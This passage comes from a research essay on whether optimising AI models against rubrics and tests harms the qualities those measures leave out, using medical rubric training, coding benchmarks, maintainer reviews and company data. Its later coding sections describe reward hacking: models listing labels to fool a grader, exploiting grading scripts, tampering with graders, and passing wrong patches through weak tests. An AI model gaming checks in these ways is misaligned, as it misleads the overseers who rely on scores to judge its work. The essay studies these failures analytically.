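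### How far training is from the maximum

*RuACT* (2026) directly measures how often criteria level off. In it, researchers from Zhejiang University and Huawei trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medical questions and recorded 122,768 pairs of a question and a criterion. Every answer in the group met the criterion in 35.7 per cent of the pairs, and none did in 25.2 per cent. The criterion distinguished between answers in the remaining 39.1 per cent. Under GRPO, which compares answers within a group, a criterion that all or none of the answers meet does not affect which answer scores higher.

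Individual criteria therefore often level off, but this rarely stops the training pressure, because the same list usually contains other criteria that only some answers meet or that no answer meets yet. Three quarters of the groups contained both criteria that every answer met and criteria that none did. Even a criterion that every answer meets protects its attribute to some degree, because an answer that stopped meeting it would lose reward.

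The model was able to meet most of the unmet criteria. When the researchers wrote a previously unmet criterion into the prompt, the untrained model's success rate on a sample of 100 rose from 1.1 to 91.3 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap. One of their medical models saw only the question during training, and its rubric score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38. The same model scored between 0.75 and 0.83 when its instructions included the rubric. The peak in training was therefore less than half the model's best score with the rubric, which was itself below the maximum of 1.

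Developers also avoid saturation on purpose. The rubric-writing template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* has an "anti-saturation" rule that most criteria should not quickly become a yes for every answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep their rubrics fixed and select the questions instead. They have the untrained model answer each question eight times and keep the question only if at least one answer gets no credit on an essential criterion. In one collection, this reduced 38,870 questions to 9,551 and lowered the model's average starting score from 0.82 to 0.42. Other developers, including Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *RARE*, replace saturated criteria during training.

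Rubric rewards have a ceiling, but in these experiments the models' scores stayed well below it during training. Mahmoud and colleagues made the closest study of what happened to attributes outside the rubric while the score was still rising.

### False credit from the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same settings. The weak verifier agreed with a reference panel 83 per cent of the time on medical answers and 76 per cent of the time on science answers, while the strong verifier agreed 92 per cent of the time in both fields. The panel consisted of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro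 and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier had begun to credit since the previous check. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because they do not count credit that only one or two panel members rejected.

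The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of the 53,447 cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as two of three required items. In another third, it gave credit for something missing from the answer, such as the reason for a recommendation. The rest were loose matches, in which an answer passed because it was on the right topic, even though it lacked the required claim. Accepting part of a requirement is the same lenient grading that removes slack in the platform example.

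False credit means that the score overstates the improvement, but the answers may still be better than before, so it is not displacement by itself. In the weak-verifier medical run, the score on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, so the final model was still better than the original. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a worse outcome with Qwen3-8B, trained on HealthBench questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as judge. As the training reward rose, the trained models satisfied less of the rubric overall, according to a panel of stronger judges.

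### What fell while the score rose

A better verifier removes much of the false credit but cannot check what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the answers of the medical model trained with the strong verifier to those of the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

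The judges without the rubric also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The table shows the original model's scores on the medical questions, how they changed after training, and the change on HealthBench questions for comparison.

| Dimension | Original model | Change after training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
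| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

These declines went below the starting level, so they count as displacement. Conciseness is the clearest case. Factual correctness is less clear because the rubrics partly covered it, though criteria that required the judge to check whether statements were true had only 3.6 per cent of the weight. This resembles the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues, in which a proxy includes an attribute but gives it too little weight.

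Inclusion criteria, which an answer could meet by containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight. Avoidance criteria, which were about avoiding errors or unwanted content, had 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. More than half of the inclusion credit was still unearned when training ended, so the losses occurred far from saturation.

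Length is the most likely link between the gains and the losses. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across training, answers to the same question that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more incorrect ones. The proportion of incorrect claims showed almost no such relationship. This suggests that the model made more errors mostly because it said more, although the correlations don't prove it. In the attribute model's terms, the limited resource was the reader's attention, and the reward barely penalized using it.

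Mahmoud and colleagues found the same direction of change in all four runs. According to one of the three judges, training with the strong verifier reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The researchers see the smaller losses on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, which give inclusion 76 per cent of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and these judges didn't see them, so their balance cannot explain the smaller losses. A more direct explanation is that answers to HealthBench questions grew only 1.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for the other medical questions.

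Several limits apply to these results:

- The comparison without a rubric covers only models of seven billion parameters. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit with the weak verifier, but the researchers did not train them with the strong one.
- The judges are language models. Their verdicts on individual criteria agree with those of medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but this check did not cover their overall preferences.
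- The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions. These listed the dimensions to score and told the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A judge with different priorities might be kinder to the trained model.
- Each configuration ran only once, so the differences between runs include an unknown amount of chance.

### When easy criteria pay for a critical one

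Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the losses to gaps in the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the losses to the weighted sum, which lets one criterion compensate for another. In the chest-pain example, an answer without the essential advice still scored 0.66. With 30 criteria of equal weight, an answer that gets the one crucial decision wrong can score 0.97.

The paper argues that training on such a sum gives a model little incentive to improve at the crucial decision. Reminding a patient to drink water may earn the same reward as recognising an emergency, but it is much easier to learn. The researchers tested this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the change of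 about one point from a harmless paraphrase.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. With the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

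The proposed remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups. In emergency medicine, these might cover ruling out danger, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the full version, a language model also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause. This is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

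When a group of criteria is rewarded only if all of them are met, the value of meeting each one depends on the others. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each of the other two with probability p, independently. A small improvement on the third then raises the expected reward by 3p² times as much as it would under a plain sum. If p is 0.3, this is about a quarter as much, so the model gains little by meeting one easy criterion in a group that will probably fail. If p is 0.9, it is 2.4 times as much, so the model has a strong incentive to meet the remaining criterion.

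The paper compares several ways of combining the criteria, each with three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
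| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| A single rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that compensation causes part of the loss. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but recovered almost nothing. At least in this experiment, length may therefore be more a by-product of the incentive than a cause of the loss.

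But every version in the table stays more than 17 points below the untrained model. The paper attributes the remaining loss to compensation between groups, because the reward still adds the groups together. Its own results make this doubtful, since appropriateness was still only 36.9 with a single group, where there is nothing to add. Compensation and gaps in the rubric probably both contribute to the loss, and the gaps may contribute more. The failure clauses work by naming harms that the original criteria left out, although removing them lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

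Grouping criteria also affects saturation, because all-or-nothing verdicts produce more ties. With a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, which gave the model nothing to learn from. These ties reduce training pressure, but most of the tied answers may not have reached the maximum reward, since a set also ties when every answer fails. A group can also take more work to satisfy than a few easy items. Models trained on the rewritten groups wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

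The effect of a weighted sum also varies by field. On a common set of 200 questions per field, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper suggests that medical rubrics give more credit for mentioning things, whereas science criteria often require a derivation. It offers no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

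The science results also show how much a finding can depend on the choice of judge. When two models compared science answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. The judges agreed more closely in medicine, where they chose the untrained model's answer in 66 and 94 per cent of pairs, and in writing, where both almost always chose the trained model's. The findings for medicine and writing are therefore much more secure than the finding for science.

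### Where fixed rubrics help

Rubrics often improve the results that developers want. Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with rubrics and compared it with one trained using a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. In relative terms, the rubric-trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the test, and Mahmoud and colleagues later used this model as their weak verifier. The GPQA-Diamond result is harder to inflate with long answers because the questions are multiple-choice.

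The best version in that study gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score, which agrees with the later finding that overall scoring preserves more appropriateness than adding up scores for individual criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed requirements specific to the question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a related weakness of many fixed rubrics: phrases such as "well-organized" recur across questions, and the model faces the same criteria at every training step. Its method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step.

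Yu and colleagues used a more careful fixed design to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles images and text, and raised its average across 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2. Training on the same source but checking only the final answer raised it to 77.4. Two features of the design address the problems above. First, the reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, so meeting optional ones cannot make up for it. Second, when a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it.

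The second feature reduced false credit. In a test with answers that never committed to a final choice, the verifier wrongly gave credit 11.5 per cent of the time with the program and 15.1 per cent without it. This design suits tasks with checkable facts. Its benchmarks mostly test whether answers are correct, so the gains are evidence that correctness improved, but little evidence about readability or concision. For each method, the reported scores come from the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, so both sets of scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new tests.

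In another positive case, Tian and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and assessed it on twelve fixed measures, including narrative coherence, dramatic effect and whether the script followed the request. Fixed rubrics raised the average score from 63.7 to 72.0 when each request had its own rubric, and to 72.8 when all requests for the same type of video shared one. The same language model wrote the initial rubrics and graded the final scripts, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. But the result is consistent with the writing gain reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

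Developers can also combine a rubric with a different kind of evidence. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes StitchCUDA, which pairs rubric scores with rewards for code that works when run. An answer that only looks right then earns nothing overall. This keeps superficial rubric scores from displacing working code, but it doesn't protect attributes that neither the rubric nor the execution test covers.

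### Larger models and broader principles

The controlled experiments above use models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. Rubrics are also used with larger models, as DeepSeek does for tasks that are hard to verify. A larger model may know more facts and so make fewer errors in a long answer, but it may also be better at finding whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger models got higher scores from the reference panel, but the share of false credit grew by about 25 percentage points at every size. These results don't suggest that scale alone fixes a weak verifier, though they cover a narrow range from which to predict how frontier models behave.

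*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of frontier models now penalize longer answers on HealthBench, a sign that length matters there too. The penalty accounts for one attribute that lists of required content tend to leave out, but it does not protect the others. In the experiment above, shorter answers were no more appropriate.

Written principles that apply to every task could cover more attributes than a checklist for a single question, because a general principle such as honesty applies even where nobody has written a specific criterion. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using principles from a written list. Its choices train a preference model, whose score serves as the reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, gives a judge model the company's written safety policies and uses the judge's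 assessment as a reward.

This breadth can keep the reward from leveling off. A preference model learns which of two answers is better, and its score generally has no level that counts as good enough, so an answer that fully satisfies a principle can still earn more by seeming slightly better than another. Applying a broad principle to a particular case also leaves the judge more room for error. Gunjal and colleagues' result with generic criteria suggests caution, although their short list of qualities is much cruder than a full written policy.

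## Does higher measured performance in coding bring unmeasured quality with it?

Writing a program that passes its tests usually requires understanding the problem, and that understanding may make the code readable, secure and easy to change. If so, training on tests also improves qualities that the tests do not measure. This would be complementarity, the condition under which neglecting an unmeasured attribute lowers the score. Coding is a good place to look for it because tests supply much of the training reward and people can inspect the code afterwards.

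### Substitutes and complements

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment. Its leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). An employer who can observe only basic skills must decide how much to pay per unit of them.

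If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best rate of pay is

a = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder further effort on the unmeasured task becomes as the teacher does more of it. The teacher therefore withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort.

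Suppose B₁ and B₂, the values of basic skills and higher-order thinking, are both 1. If the tasks are substitutes and the ratio is 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 per unit, half of what basic skills are worth. If they are complements and the ratio is −0.5, effort on basic skills makes the other task easier, and the employer should pay 1.5. If the tasks are substitutes with a ratio of 0.5 but higher-order thinking is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so any reward for test scores does harm. The argument assumes that teachers do some unmeasured work without being paid for it, since otherwise there would be no such work to lose.

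This formula includes the interaction between the tasks in the agent's costs but, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, not the corresponding interaction in the employer's benefits. Complementarity in production, where doing one task well makes the other easier, limits displacement. Complementarity in value, where people get little from one attribute without the other, does not, because an agent paid only for the first attribute takes no account of it. It only increases the loss from neglecting the second.

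In their home-remodelling example, finishing on time is measurable, while courtesy and attention to detail are not, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor can move effort freely between meeting the deadline and the unmeasured parts of the job. The best contract then pays no bonus for finishing on time, even to a contractor who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would draw all the effort to the deadline.

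A language model has limited time, tokens and capacity to learn, though it has no private cost of effort in the economists' sense. Wang and Huang's model of AI agents starts from a similarly limited budget. Good work on one attribute may or may not help with another, and for coding, both the direction and the size of this effect are open questions.

### A worked example

Let A be measured quality, such as passing tests, and B unmeasured quality, such as readability. People want A + B. The agent maximises A alone, subject to

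A² + B² − 2cAB = 100

where c is the strength of complementarity in production. With c = 0, the agent picks (10, 0). The best available total is 14.1, at (7.1, 7.1), so the agent's choice is 29 per cent below it. With c = 0.6, the agent picks (12.5, 7.5), for a total of 20. The best total is now 22.4, so the shortfall is 11 per cent. In general, the agent achieves a share √((1 + c)/2) of the best total.

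If people instead value A × B, so that each attribute is worth little without the other, the agent makes the same choices, but the loss rises from 29 to 100 per cent when c = 0 and from 11 to 25 per cent when c = 0.6.

How the agent reaches its final choice also matters. The table shows an agent with c = 0.6 that starts with no measured quality and keeps raising A while using the whole budget.

| Measured quality (A) | Unmeasured quality (B) | Total |
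|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 11.2 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 12 | 10 | 22 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 20 |

Measured and unmeasured quality both rise at first, so someone who checked both at this stage might conclude that the tests were enough. Past (7.5, 12.5), unmeasured quality falls, and the last step raises measured quality by 4 per cent while reducing unmeasured quality by a quarter. With c = 0, B falls from the first step.

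If a more capable agent has a budget of 225 instead of 100, then with c = 0.6 it ends at (18.75, 11.25). Both attributes are 50 per cent higher than for the weaker agent, although each agent has pushed A as far as it can. Comparisons between generations of models therefore mix the effect of a larger budget with that of harder optimisation. Unmeasured quality may rise from one generation to the next even while training on tests lowers it within each generation.

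### What maintainers think of passing code

In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study of AI-written code that had already passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real issues from open-source software projects and grades each proposed fix by running tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, from three of those projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one.

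Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time scores 50 per cent. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

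Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR warns against treating the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.

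The gap looks larger when expressed as task length. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes if it means maintainers would accept the code. These estimates are less stable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate.

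For displacement, the change over time in the gap between test scores and merge rates matters more than its size. Merge rates improved by 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, this is weak evidence that the gap is growing. The evidence is still weaker among models that were the best available when released, where the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, merge rates improved faster than test scores.

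The reasons for rejection are more informative, because a merge decision depends on both measured and unmeasured quality. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, so a model that passes more tests can get more patches merged without improving its style. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and the share that maintainers accepted hardly rose. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was better code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

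Partial complementarity would produce a gap like this one of 24 points. In the worked example, the agent with c = 0.6 ends with 12.5 of measured quality and 7.5 of unmeasured quality, but it may have started with less of both. Establishing displacement would require evidence that unmeasured quality falls as optimisation proceeds, which METR's study does not show.

### Cleaner code in some models, messier in others

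The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) provides later evidence from a review of 628 studies and new experiments. Across thirteen current models, the maintainability and security of code rise with general capability, but its efficiency does not, so different aspects of quality need not improve together. Frontier agents also still write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects.

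*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures quality in a more demanding setting. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a program to meet a first specification and then extends its own code as the specification changes, over 3 to 8 stages (196 across all problems). The agent never sees the tests. The benchmark tracks two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them, with each function weighted by its complexity times the square root of its length.

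| Model | Stages solved, ignoring earlier requirements (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 21.9 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 26.0 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 23.5 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Opus 4.5 | 17.3 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models solved more stages and wrote much cleaner code. Anthropic's also solved more, but their code became slightly messier. This change is small compared with the variation between individual programs (a standard deviation of about 0.2 on both measures), so it is weak evidence of displacement. The contrast between the developers is still evidence against the idea that higher scores automatically bring clean code. Something else that differs between them, perhaps a direct reward for quality, seems to matter too. Even a direct reward doesn't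 guarantee clean code, since Cursor's Composer 2, whose reward covers coding style, scored 0.72 on erosion and 0.45 on verbosity, close to Opus 4.5.

### Long runs of edits

The trend is clearer within a single project. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding another near-identical pair of branches for each new option. Erosion also rose in the histories of 53 per cent of 473 human-maintained projects, but much more slowly, at a median of 0.005 per sampled change compared with an average of 0.026 per stage for the agents. The comparison is rough, because the agents were building new programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were mature.

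Poor structure makes the next change harder, so clean code and passing tests may well be complements over the life of a project. But the agent gets no credit at one stage for making the next one easier, and a training reward that ends with the task gives no such credit either.

Their experiment with prompts also suggests that clean code helped little within these runs. An instruction to avoid wasteful code and over-engineering cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test, old and new, also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. That share fell by 1.5 points for GPT 5.4 and did not fall for GPT 5.3 Codex. If clean code helped much, the cleaner programs should have passed more tests in the later stages, but overall they passed fewer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the drop for GPT 5.5 is 11 stages out of 196, and the baseline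 for each model is its best run, which probably overstates the baseline.

Kadam tested the trade-off in reverse, optimising code quality and measuring the effect on correctness. One technique gives a model the warnings from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and prompts the model to fix the code. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, this lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though each repair had to pass the public tests. But on contest problems published after the models' training data ended, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than chance would explain. HumanEval+ problems have probably leaked into training data, so much of the loss may come from altering memorised answers. The evidence that clean code conflicts with correct code is therefore weak for short problems and somewhat stronger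 for long projects.

### Output and review in companies

In ordinary use, companies choose the proxy themselves. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure. The researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI use, a factor of about 1.46 in their preferred model.

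The obvious quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Pull requests also got larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that a steady merge rate is little evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

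The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so by a rough calculation the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds. Human attention therefore grew in total but fell by nearly half per change, and whether it was displaced depends on which measure is used. Attention per change is probably the relevant measure for catching defects, and the company's target did not include it.

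*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no trace of AI. Longer code alone can produce some of this decline. Still, the decline makes a merge a weaker sign of quality than it was in 2024, which matters for developers who use past merges to judge or train coding models.

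Longer-term evidence is mixed. Kadam cites a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Their gains in speed were temporary, but the increases in code complexity and analyser warnings persisted. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no extra difficulty extending code that others had written with AI help.

Demand for finished software is another indication of its quality. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Using all three generations of AI tools raised a developer's commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180 per cent, the projects they worked on by 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

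Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and later human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If, for illustration, the two count equally in producing a release and human effort stays fixed, unlimited AI output would raise releases by only 26 per cent. A company whose reviewers and testers are overloaded therefore gains little from more commits. This complementarity is between code and people's work on it, so it does not establish that tested code is also good code. Releases still rose, so the figures show no displacement, only a gain that shrinks before it reaches users. Demirer and colleagues can judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or people have yet to discover them.

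### What happens during training

To isolate the effect of optimisation, researchers have to track an omitted attribute while a model trains, rather than compare finished models. Few researchers do this. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any kind of quality besides the one they set out to improve.

The most careful experiment of this kind supports complementarity. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises. The reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, in one arm, and from a separate set of about a hundred in the other. The omitted attribute in the first arm was correct behaviour on whatever the original tests did not check. Zhang published the analysis plan in advance and ran each arm five times for 400 steps.

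Both arms improved on new exercises when graded by the stricter tests. The arm with the stricter reward finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, and Zhang ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. Training on weak tests therefore brought nearly all the unmeasured correctness that training on strong tests did. The weak tests rewarded wrong programs and inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but the amount of wrong code they rewarded did not grow, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results.

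*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a less favourable case, in which models of 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on unit tests combined with a security score. When the score came from a static analyser or a model trained to judge security, the smaller model's reward kept rising, but the share of its programs that were both working and secure eventually fell on new tasks. Combining these two scores did not help, while a security score based on running the code held up better.

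This is a falling slope of the kind that displacement requires, with two qualifications. First, the reward included security but measured it poorly. Second, the outcome counts only programs that both work and are secure, so a drop in either could explain the fall. The decline was also clearest in the smaller model, which gives some reason to expect less of it in larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

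### When an exploit is cheaper than good work

In both experiments and the worked example, the measured result depends partly on real quality. Complementarity should disappear when a model can pass in some other way that takes less effort than good work. It might rewrite the program that grades it, store the expected answers, or define an object that counts as equal to anything. None of these requires readable, secure or even correct code, so the unmeasured attributes no longer contribute to the score.

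Weak tests can let measured performance rise without unmeasured quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises an audit in which an automated attacker, allowed repeated attempts, found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled. A single attempt succeeded on 18.4 per cent. The attacker was searching for such patches, so an ordinary model would find fewer of them.

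Trained models do find some exploits. In one benchmark that the paper describes, a model is meant to work out a general rule from examples, but the grader checks only the labels that the rule assigns. After training, models listed the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks. Across 13 frontier models using software tools, the rate of exploiting grading scripts ranged from 0 to 22.3 per cent. The rate of 0 suggests that models do not inevitably use an exploit when one is available.

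Whether higher measured performance in coding brings unmeasured quality with it probably depends largely on how hard the training tasks are. An exploit earns no extra reward on a task that honest attempts nearly always pass, but if they nearly always fail, GRPO reinforces a successful exploit as much as it would a real solution. Developers who replace solved tasks with harder ones therefore concentrate training where good work is most difficult and exploits offer the greatest advantage over honest attempts. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying task difficulty while holding the available exploits fixed.

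An exploit must also be reusable to spread, which may be why wrong code did not increase in Zhang's experiment. In the largest category Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different and each looked like an honest attempt at its own exercise, so learning one would not help on the next. Listing the labels or tampering with the grader works on many tasks, so training can strengthen it each time. Zhang's exercises were also short and the models small. Zhang cites work on long agentic tasks in which the verification gap widens by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

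Adding quality to the reward can give models a second measure to exploit. Kadam's review includes fixes that satisfied an analyser but not human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code because it contains few faults. Better tests are a more direct remedy because they make it harder to pass without doing the work, but they are hard to produce automatically. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which language models wrote tests to close gaps in the existing ones, and 61.9 per cent of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. Training on such tests would penalise good work along with the exploits.

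## Do measured results in AI-run research track its unmeasured quality?

Research has fewer quick checks than programming, where a test suite can run in minutes. Other researchers often have to try building on a finding before it becomes clear whether it is new, follows from the evidence and matters to anyone, and sometimes only a handful of specialists can judge. Complementarity is therefore harder to rely on, because a long time can pass before anyone marks down a weak result.

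Expert judgement is also noisy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two trials at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in safety research, AI-written work could look compelling but contain critical errors that nobody detects, leaving developers confident that they have succeeded.

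How much a score leaves out depends on the kind of research. Checking a proof by machine measures its correctness almost completely but doesn't measure its importance. A numeric target measures only the quantity it is defined on, and an open-ended paper has no agreed score.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can state a theorem and write its proof. A program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. An author who skips a step must mark the gap, and the marker is easy to search for. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such markers.

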